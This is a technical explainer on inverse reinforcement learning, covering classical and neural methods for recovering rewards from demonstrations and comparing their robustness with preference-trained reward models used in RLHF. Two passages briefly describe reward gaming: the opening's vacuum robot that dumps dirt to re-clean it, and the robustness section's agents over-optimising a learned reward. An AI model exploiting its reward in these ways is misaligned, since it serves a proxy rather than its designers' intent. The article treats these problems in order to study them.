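# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering rewards from demonstrations, and how robust they are compared with reward models trained on preferences

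## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The agent might be a driver, a helicopter pilot or someone writing an answer to a question. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation (or to each action in a situation), with higher numbers for whatever the agent seems to want. A machine can then pursue the same aim in its own way. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function written by a designer, and the machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward.

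People want to infer rewards because they are bad at writing them. A vacuum robot that earns a point each time it cleans up dirt earns the most points by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) that the designer of a self-driving car would have to list everything a good driver attends to and weight each item, including exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Most drivers couldn't produce such a list, but a car can record how they drive.

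### From reward to behaviour and back

Both problems rest on the same model of a task, the Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. The *states* are the positions and speeds of the cars. The *actions* are what the driver can do next, such as braking or accelerating. The *dynamics*, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and the word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The *reward*, R(s, a), might be +1 for an action that brings the merging car's speed closer to the traffic's and −1 for one that does the opposite. (That isn't yet a good reward. It ignores the gap that a safe driver leaves to the cars in front and behind, so the designer would have to keep tuning it.)

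The remaining ingredient is a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The *return* of a drive is the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value of a policy is the return it earns on average.

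In the forward problem, the learner has the reward, knows the dynamics or can try actions out, and looks for the policy with the highest value. In the inverse problem, the learner has a set of demonstrations instead of the reward, each a sequence of states and actions. It looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations, usually assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally or close to it. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any set of demonstrations, and much of the research on IRL is about how to rule out answers like that.

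### Why want the reward?

Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, one use he had in mind was modelling the behaviour of humans and animals, whose rewards are unknown; lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, presented three algorithms and proposed a more practical use, apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert by recovering the expert's reward. Alexander quotes them as calling the reward, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

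A reward is plausibly more succinct than a policy, because a policy has to cover every state the driver might meet, while a reward may consist of a handful of weights. Arora and Doshi describe the helicopter project that first drew wide attention to IRL. The researchers reduced an expert pilot's preferences to weights on 24 features of the flight, then used that reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

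Transferability matters more here. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the basic point that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy useless while the reward still holds. On a wet road, for example, a driver has to brake at a different point but still wants to avoid hitting the car in front.

Economists developed the same idea separately. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have converged on very similar mathematics. One of their examples shows why it is useful to recover preferences more clearly than most robotics examples do. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has hardly varied, so past data don't show how Danes would behave under a low one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car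 buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only imitated Danes' current behaviour, however accurately, could not have forecast the effects of this change.

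Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe to be the largest published application of IRL. It inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and the routes it recommended were 16–24% better on the project's measure of route quality. A reward function that large is perhaps not succinct, but the method clearly works at scale.

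None of this establishes that a recovered reward will transfer in a given case, and careful authors don't claim that it does. The McGill slides call the reward's superiority over the policy a "presupposition". *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, says only that a reward can reveal more about a task than a policy "in certain cases", and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) says that a reward can transfer "in principle". An early result supports this caution. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm yields a policy nearly as good as the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward. Matching the expert on the demonstrated task is therefore weak evidence that a machine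 has learned the expert's aim, and testing whether it has requires changing something about the task.

### Three ways to use human data

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which doesn't infer a reward. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy, choosing the π that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable given the recorded states. For a language model, this is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the dynamics just append the token to the text.

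A cloned policy learns only from states that the demonstrator visited, so one mistake can lead it to unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) restates a theorem of Ross and colleagues about how these mistakes accumulate. If the policy errs at rate ε on the demonstrator's own states, the best general guarantee on the number of mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is ten mistakes. If the demonstrator also labels the states that the policy reaches, the guarantee improves to Tε, or a tenth of a mistake.

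IRL infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it, typically by letting the learner act in the environment or a simulator. Sun and van der Schaar stress that this access to the dynamics keeps errors from compounding. So when IRL beats behavioural cloning, the gain may come mostly from this practice rather than from the quality of the reward. Some imitation methods also let the learner practise, but don't try to recover a reusable reward.

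Preference reward models start from a different kind of data. A person looks at two behaviours, or two answers to the same prompt, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

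In its older, narrower sense, IRL means inferring a hidden objective from demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar also count RLHF as a form of IRL, since it too infers a hidden objective from human data. Their broader usage is defensible, but it makes it impossible to compare IRL and RLHF as separate methods.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, became interested in IRL because it seemed able to learn human aims without anyone having to spell them out. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans name Russell as the most prominent advocate of this plan. They explain that part of the appeal was the amount of data available. Supervised learning needs examples that people label for the purpose, whereas IRL might learn from any record of human behaviour, including social network logs, videos, and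 even history books and novels.

They also doubted that most of this material was usable. IRL requires a list of states and actions, as well as the dynamics. A film of two pilots in a cockpit contains neither. The frames show only a small part of the situation and skip forward in time, and an action may be a nod or a nudge on the controls. Clicks on a web page are neatly recorded, but they cover only what people do on a computer.

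Comparisons avoid much of this difficulty, because the person only has to recognise good behaviour. Alexander gives the example of a simulated body learning to run. Anybody can see whether it is running properly, but almost nobody could work out the control signals needed to make it run. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train a reward model, in the paper that Sun and van der Schaar call the seminal work on RLHF. Comparisons also became more practical than demonstrations as language models came into wide use. Sun and van der Schaar say that asking users to write ideal responses at scale is prohibitively expensive and mentally taxing, while most people can choose the better of two responses. A model trained on comparisons can also surpass the people who judge it, since they can prefer an answer they could not have written. Preference models became a standard part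 of training for conversational systems.

These are good reasons, but they are almost all about the cost and scope of the data, and don't bear directly on whether the learned reward is robust. Ng and Russell's argument doesn't settle the question in favour of IRL either, because they compared rewards with policies, and a preference reward model is also a reward. Both kinds should share whatever succinctness and transferability rewards have in general. If they differ, it will be because of what the data contain. Demonstrations show mostly good behaviour, while comparisons can show worse behaviour alongside better, though only within the range of behaviour that somebody thought to compare. With such different training, the two rewards will probably fail in different places.

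### Four tests of robustness

"Robust" can mean several things here, and a reward may pass one test while failing another.

*Transfer to new dynamics* means using the reward under dynamics other than those in which the learner inferred it: the same motorway in snow, say, or a heavier car. Villin and colleagues give an exact measure. Take the new dynamics P, compute the policy that is optimal there for the learned reward, and score that policy by the demonstrator's true reward. The loss is the shortfall from the best possible score:

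loss(r, P) = (value under P of the best policy for the true reward) − (value under P of the best policy for r)

with both values in units of the true reward. They then take the worst loss over a whole set of dynamics. The measure requires knowing the true reward, which in practice confines it to experiments where the researcher wrote that reward and hid it from the learner.

*Relearning by a new agent* keeps the dynamics and replaces the policy. The experimenter freezes the reward, discards the policy trained with it, and trains a new one from scratch. The reward can fail this test, even though it seems easier than transfer, because an untrained policy reaches states that neither the demonstrator nor the first policy visited, and the reward may be meaningless there.

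A reward can pass one of these two tests and fail the other. Rawat and Rust mention one such reward, the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities, log π(a | s), which fits the demonstrations perfectly. IRL commonly assumes that agents also earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Under that assumption, a new agent trained on this reward will learn exactly the demonstrator's policy. It will learn the same policy in snow, too, because the reward only restates the old policy.

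*Resistance to over-optimisation* is how far an agent can raise its learned reward before its true performance starts to fall. The learned reward is an estimate, so the more thoroughly an agent searches for high-scoring behaviour, the more likely it is to find behaviour that scores well only because the estimate is wrong about it. Researchers can test for this by training the agent for longer, or by picking the best of more and more candidates, while tracking both the learned reward and true performance.

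Testing *accuracy on new inputs* involves no policy training. The reward model scores drives, prompts or answers unlike those in its training data, and the researcher compares its ranking with the true reward or human judgments. For language models, this test largely replaces transfer because the dynamics never change, since the next state is always the old text plus one token. The reward model will instead have to score new prompts and new kinds of answer.

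On which of these four tests, if any, does a reward recovered from demonstrations beat a reward model trained on preferences? Few studies have run the same test on both, so much of the answer has to come from experiments on only one of them.

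## How is a reward computed from demonstrations?

To compute a reward, an algorithm needs both the demonstrations and a rule for how an agent with a given reward would act. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this rule a behavioural model. The four classical methods of IRL differ mainly in this rule and in how they choose among the many rewards that fit the demonstrations.

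A small task shows how the four methods differ. From a start state, action a leads to room X and action b leads to room Y, and then the episode ends. The transitions are deterministic, and a single step needs no discounting. An expert does the task 100 times and picks X 80 times. Most people would guess that the expert prefers X, though not overwhelmingly. Two of the methods can't produce that answer because they don't explain why an agent with a fixed preference would vary its choice.

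### Making the expert's policy optimal

The oldest method, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from the expert's entire policy rather than from recordings. Ng and Russell assume that this policy is optimal and gives one action for each of a finite number of states, and that the learner knows the dynamics exactly.

Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and P_a for the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a. P_E is the same table for an agent that always takes the expert's action. Under the expert's policy, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so V = R + γP_E V. Solving for V gives

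V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. If the policy is optimal, switching to another action can't raise this value in any state. The Gradient gives the exact condition: the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

The left side is the average value of the next state after the expert's action, minus the average after action a.

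These inequalities are all linear in R, so standard software for linear programming (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints) can search the rewards that satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them too, so Ng and Russell added two preferences of their own. They wanted the expert's action to lead the next best action by as much as possible, and they wanted most states to have no reward at all:

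maximise Σₛ (lead of the expert's action over the next best in s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|, with |R(s)| ≤ R_max

Without the bound R_max, the program could make the leads arbitrarily large by scaling up all the rewards. The penalty λ removes small rewards, and a larger λ leaves rewards in fewer states. The method needs no loop, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) classes the problem as convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

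In the two-room task, suppose the learner rounds the expert's behaviour to "always a". The only constraint is then R(X) ≥ R(Y), and the learner maximises R(X) − R(Y) − λ(|R(X)| + |R(Y)|). This gives R(X) = R_max and R(Y) = −R_max for any λ below 1, and zero for both rewards for any λ above 1. The designer's choices of λ and R_max therefore determine the size of the preference.

Rounding also throws away the 20 visits to Y. If the learner keeps them and still assumes that the expert is strictly optimal, then R(X) ≥ R(Y) and R(Y) ≥ R(X), because an optimal agent never takes a worse action. The two rewards must be equal, which makes the expert indifferent. The same would be true of an expert who went to X 99 times out of 100. Without an assumption about noise in the expert's choices, the learner can't infer the strength of a preference from the proportions.

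Some later versions allow exceptions. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version in which the expert's action must beat every alternative by a margin of 1, but a slack term allows some shortfall. The program can then still be solved when the data are contradictory, although the margin of 1 is again only a convention. Another weakness is the assumption that the learner knows the dynamics. According to *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), no earlier method guaranteed that a reward computed from estimated dynamics would make the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics. The paper gives such a guarantee for a variant of the linear program, and this variant outperformed the original in the paper's experiments.

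Ng and Russell also proposed an algorithm for the more usual case, in which the learner has only recordings of the expert. The reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state, such as a car's speed or lane. The learner guesses the weights, finds the best policy for them, and adds that policy to a list. It then looks for new weights under which the expert scores higher than every policy on the list. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this algorithm as an important first step, but not a very practical or efficient one. Four years after Ng and Russell's paper, Abbeel and Ng published a method that used much the same loop and came with a proof.

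### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying, perhaps without success, to maximise a reward R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a known list of features and w an unknown list of weights. For any policy π they define the *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature in an average run:

μ(π) = average of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). So if the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, the learner gets as much reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights to make their absolute values sum to at most 1, so if the feature expectations are a distance ε apart, the two policies' values differ by at most ε. Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, points out that the method takes only the expert's average feature counts from the demonstrations.

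To find a matching policy, the learner goes through this loop:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t. That is, maximise t subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ_j + t for each earlier policy j, where μ_E is the expert's average.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for these weights, estimate its feature expectations and go back to step 2.

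Step 2 gives *maximum-margin* IRL its name. It is the calculation behind the support vector machine, a classifier that puts the widest possible gap between two groups of points. Here one group contains only the expert. When the loop stops, some blend of the policies matches the expert to within ε. A blend picks one policy at random before each run and follows it throughout. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, which converged slightly faster in their tests. Its new weights point from the nearest blend found so far towards the expert.

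With one feature per room, the expert's average in the two-room task is (0.8, 0.2). Suppose the loop starts from the policy "always Y", whose average is (0, 1). The maximum-margin weights are then 0.71 for X and −0.71 for Y, and the best policy for them is "always X", with an average of (1, 0). The expert must now score higher than both policies, but beating "always Y" requires a higher weight on X, while beating "always X" requires a higher weight on Y. The best margin is therefore zero, with equal weights, and the loop stops. Mixing "always X" and "always Y" in a 4:1 ratio reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, but the final weights imply that the expert is indifferent between the rooms, and the previous weights imply that it should never visit Y.

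Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the policy, and their experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than it assumes. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible return, their formula shows that about 12,000 demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence. In their experiments on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where the reward depended on which of 64 regions the agent was in, the learner came close to the expert after a handful of demonstrations, while copying the expert directly took many more.

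They also taught a simulated car five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration each. The car recognisably reproduced each style, and most of the weights look sensible. For example, the weight for collisions is negative after a careful demonstration and positive after one in which the driver tried to hit other cars. But for the style "stay in the middle lane and ignore everyone", the weights are 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane, and only about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. With these weights, if the middle lane were closed, the car would prefer driving off the road to using either of the other lanes. The demonstrator never left the middle lane, so the data don't support any ranking of the alternatives.

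### Assuming a noisy expert

Maximum-margin methods have particular trouble with demonstrators who make mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to a version by Ratliff and colleagues because often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The two-room task is such a case. They also object that feature matching is ambiguous, since many blends of policies can have the same feature counts and Abbeel and Ng give no principled way to choose one.

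Their solution is to choose the distribution over paths with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, among all those that match the expert's features. The learner then favours no path more than the match requires. For tasks without randomness, the result is

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where f(path) is the path's total of each feature, θ is the list of reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a definite claim about the demonstrator. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a path by e, about 2.72. Cheap mistakes are common and expensive ones rare.

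The learner picks the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The slope of the log-probability has a convenient form:

slope = (expert's average feature counts) − (feature counts expected under θ)

If the expert spends more time on motorways than the current weights predict, the weight on motorways goes up. At the best fit, the slope is zero and the predicted features match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the policy still applies.

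Listing every path to get the expected feature counts is impractical, since three choices at each of twenty junctions already make 3.5 billion paths. Ziebart and colleagues instead use two passes. The backward pass starts at the end of the task and computes, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all ways of continuing. An action's probability is its share of that sum. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute how often the agent would visit each state. These visit frequencies give the expected feature counts, which the learner uses to adjust the weights before repeating both passes.

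In the two-room task there are only two paths, and the formula reduces to

P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(X) − R(Y))))

Both weights start at zero, and the step size is 1. The prediction for X is 50% and the expert's share is 80%, so the weight of X rises by 0.3. The prediction for Y is 50% and the expert's share is 20%, so the weight of Y falls by 0.3. The gap between the rooms' weights is now 0.6 and the prediction for X is 65%, so the next update has a smaller error to correct.

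| Updates | R(X) | R(Y) | Gap | Predicted share for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.91 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 1.08 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.68 | −0.68 | 1.37 | 80% |
| Limit | 0.69 | −0.69 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 80% |

The limit is the logarithm of the expert's 80-to-20 odds. Unlike the linear programme and feature matching, this method recovers a moderate preference for X.

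The demonstrations determine only the gap between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for P(path) by the same number, so the prediction stays at 80%. The values 0.69 and −0.69 come from starting both weights at zero. If both weights started at 10, the same updates would end at 10.69 and 9.31, which fit the data equally well.

Even the size of the gap depends on the assumed noise. Ziebart and colleagues' formula has a *temperature* of 1. With a temperature T, the learner divides each reward by T before taking the exponential, and the best-fitting gap becomes T × ln 4. The gap is 0.14 for a steadier expert with T = 0.1, and 2.77 for a more erratic one with T = 2. As T approaches zero, the expert becomes strictly optimal and the gap vanishes, the same indifference that the linear constraints forced earlier. The 80 visits show that X is better,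 but the learner can measure how much better only in units of the expert's noise. If that noise doesn't follow the formula, the gap will be wrong, however many runs the learner sees.

The two-room formula is also the Bradley–Terry model from preference learning. When only two paths exist, walking to X provides the same data as saying that X is better than Y. In a larger task, a demonstration is a choice of one path over all the others, most of which nobody examines.

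Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described things like road type, speed and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 75.3% for maximum-margin weights and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. So drivers care about something besides time, and the noise model helps to find it, but travel time alone explains most of what the taxis did. The test trips came from the same city and drivers as the training trips.

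The mathematics suited Pittsburgh's roads because a driver's actions have predictable results, such as a left turn taking the driver left. When actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Researchers later developed maximum causal entropy IRL to handle such tasks properly, and Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote a primer on it.

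### Keeping every reward that fits

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, question whether a learner should settle on one reward. In one of their examples, the expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of three states. The expert may be trying to reach any one of them, and its behaviour doesn't show which. Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a probability for every possible reward.

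They begin with a *prior*, P(R), which states how plausible each reward is before the learner sees any behaviour. Their behavioural model works one decision at a time:

P(a | s, R) is proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

Here Q*(s, a, R) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number α expresses confidence in the expert. At α = 0 the expert acts at random, and a large α means an expert who almost never errs. Bayes' theorem then gives the *posterior*, the probability of each reward in light of the demonstrations:

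P(R | demonstrations) is proportional to P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

With α = 1 and a flat prior over the gap, the most probable gap in the two-room task is again ln 4, or about 1.386, but the posterior also measures the uncertainty. Its standard deviation is about 0.25, so gaps between roughly 0.9 and 1.9 remain plausible. If the expert had made only 10 runs and gone to X in 8, maximum-entropy IRL would still return 1.386 without any measure of uncertainty, while the standard deviation of the posterior would be about 0.88. More runs reduce the uncertainty about the gap, but not about the average of the two rewards. If the priors on the two rewards are independent bell curves of the same width, the posterior for the average is exactly the prior, even after a million runs.

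A learner that needs one reward can take the mean of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the mean reward also has the smallest expected loss, given the learner's uncertainty. This is because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The argument doesn't depend on which dynamics the expert acted under, so it would also hold in a changed environment, as long as the prior and α were right. The mean can still be an odd description of the expert. In the example with three states, it gives each state a middling reward, though the expert may care about only one.

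The prior makes explicit the assumptions about rewards that earlier methods built in through penalties and margins. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's linear programme, given a complete and optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The penalty λ therefore represents a belief that most rewards are close to zero. Other priors can represent other beliefs just as easily. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar situations have similar rewards, since whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure.

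Computing the posterior exactly is too hard, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from it:

1. Pick a random reward and find its optimal policy.
2. Change the reward of one state slightly.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal, and repair it if it isn't.
4. Move to the new reward with a probability that depends on how much more or less probable it is than the old one, then return to step 2.

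After enough steps, the rewards PolicyWalk has visited approximate the posterior, and their average approximates its mean. In simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's method. The test conditions favoured PolicyWalk, because the simulated experts were designed to be imperfect and Ng and Russell assume perfect ones.

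Because the Bayesian model judges one decision at a time, it can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. One route branches off at the start, while the other two share a first stretch and then separate. The Bayesian model splits the probability evenly at each junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. A learner that assumes the wrong model would mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference. On the Pittsburgh data, the choice of model made little difference to the predicted routes. With weights learned by the one-decision model, predicted routes shared 77.7% of their distance with the actual routes, one percentage point less than with maximum entropy.

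### Why the computation is slow

Except for the original linear programme, which starts from a known policy, all these methods repeatedly solve the forward problem. To judge a candidate reward, the learner has to work out how an agent with that reward would behave. Abbeel and Ng's method solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for every new set of weights, maximum-entropy IRL repeats its two passes at every update, and Bayesian IRL needs optimal values for every reward it considers. Arora and Doshi list this computation among the main obstacles to IRL, because it grows disproportionately with the size of the task.

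The road network in the Pittsburgh data has 900,000 possible moves between segments. If routes can be 100 segments long, one backward pass takes 100 sweeps over those moves, or 90 million small calculations. Each destination needs its own pass, and the training set had about 1,850 trips, so one update of the weights could take more than 160 billion calculations. Ziebart and colleagues avoided much of this computation by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good routes for each trip.

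Other researchers have looked for ways to do less work per candidate reward. PolicyWalk reuses the old policy, since a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy little or not at all. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes each sampling step much simpler and scales better than PolicyWalk in its tests. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (2008) replaces the whole apprenticeship loop with one linear programme, which ran up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods, though it is designed to produce a good policy rather than recover the reward.

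Even with these savings, the methods need a manageable list of states, known dynamics and hand-chosen features. A robot with a camera has none of these, so for such tasks researchers replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and only partly solved the forward problem at each update.

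## How is it done with neural networks?

The network takes a state, such as a robot's joint angles, and outputs a reward. The training rule from maximum-entropy IRL still works. It raises the reward along the demonstrated paths and lowers it along the paths that the current reward predicts. To predict those paths without fully solving the forward problem, several groups from 2016 onward alternated between improving the policy a little and updating the reward a little.

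### Estimating the sum from the learner's own attempts

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, keep the maximum-entropy formula for the probability of a path, except that R(path) is now the total of the network's rewards along it. (They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) They estimate Z, the formula's sum over all possible paths, from paths that the learner's own policy produces. If the policy produces a path with probability q(path), then

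Z ≈ average over sampled paths of exp(R(path)) / q(path)

Dividing by q corrects for the policy taking some paths more often than others.

The two-room task shows how much the estimate of Z depends on the policy. At the fitted rewards of 0.69 for X and −0.69 for Y, the exponentials are 2 and 0.5, so Z is 2.5. Suppose the learner goes to X in only 1% of its runs. A run to X contributes 2/0.01 = 200 to the average, and a run to Y contributes about 0.51. Ten runs will most likely all go to Y, giving an estimate of about a fifth of the true value. If the learner goes to X 80% of the time, every run contributes exactly 2.5, so a single run is enough. The best policy for estimating Z is therefore the one the current reward predicts, so improving the policy also improves the next update of the reward.

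Each round of guided cost learning runs the policy, adds the new paths to the earlier ones, updates the reward using these paths and the demonstrations, and then improves the policy. Limiting how much the policy can change in one round keeps it from overfitting to an inaccurate early reward.

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, which people gave by guiding the arm by hand. In one task, the robot had to put a plate gently into a dish rack. It cracked a plate when it used a hand-written cost function. In the other task, it had to pour almonds into a cup that it located by camera. Guided cost learning succeeded in 100% of the plate trials and 84.7% of the pouring trials, compared with 0% and 10% for an earlier method that doesn't adapt its sample paths to the reward. A linear reward never succeeded at pouring,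 so the network was necessary for that task.

Those figures come from policies trained while the reward was still changing. When the researchers fixed the pouring reward and optimised a policy on it for new cup positions, success fell to 34%. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex motor skills the learned cost functions explain the demonstrations "only locally", and point out that one can keep the policy and discard the cost function. That is a sensible way to get a working robot, but it gives up the reusable reward that was supposed to be IRL's advantage.

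### Matching behaviour with a discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also question whether a learner needs a reward if its aim is to imitate. They prove that if maximum-entropy IRL places no restriction on the reward, reinforcement learning on the recovered reward produces a policy with the same *occupancy measure* as the expert, meaning that it visits each state and takes each action there equally often, with later visits discounted. A learner could therefore skip the reward and match these frequencies directly. With only a few demonstrations, an exact match would forbid everything the expert didn't happen to do, so the learner needs a measure of mismatch that tolerates some differences.

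Ho and Ermon took theirs from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the policy produces the fakes. The discriminator D(s, a) estimates the probability that an action in a state came from the demonstrations. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that it came from the learner.) Training adjusts D to maximise

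(average of log D over the demonstrations) + (average of log(1 − D) over the learner's behaviour)

The policy then takes a small step towards higher reward, where the reward is −log(1 − D), and the two updates alternate. For any given policy, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = expert's frequency / (expert's frequency + learner's frequency)

On the harder of nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL needed about as many trials as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts on the true reward. That is a lot of practice, but the older methods need many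 runs of reinforcement learning and GAIL needs only one.

Rawat and Rust give a statistical reason why adversarial methods work on such large tasks. In feature matching, a designer chooses in advance which averages the learner must match, whereas a discriminator finds whichever differences currently distinguish the learner from the demonstrator. With enough data, a logistic discriminator also weights those differences in the statistically optimal way.

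Once the policy matches the expert, the two frequencies are equal and the best discriminator outputs one half for every state and action. A reward computed from this output is the same everywhere, so a new agent can't learn anything from it. This doesn't defeat GAIL's purpose, since Ho and Ermon wanted a policy. But GAIL's final score isn't a recovered reward, even though reinforcement learning used that score as a reward throughout training.

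### Keeping a reward inside the discriminator

In the same year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to a generative adversarial network with one change. The discriminator receives the policy's own probabilities as an input, so it has to learn only the expert's side of the comparison. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a practical algorithm, AIRL. They judge single steps, because a version that judged whole paths gave very noisy estimates and was ineffective on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks. AIRL's discriminator is

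D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) comes straight from the current policy and f is the part that training adjusts. One round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train f so that D separates the demonstrations from these recordings.
3. Set the reward to log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

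The term −log π gives the policy a bonus for choosing actions to which it currently assigns low probability. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes this same bonus for varied behaviour, so f acts as the reward.

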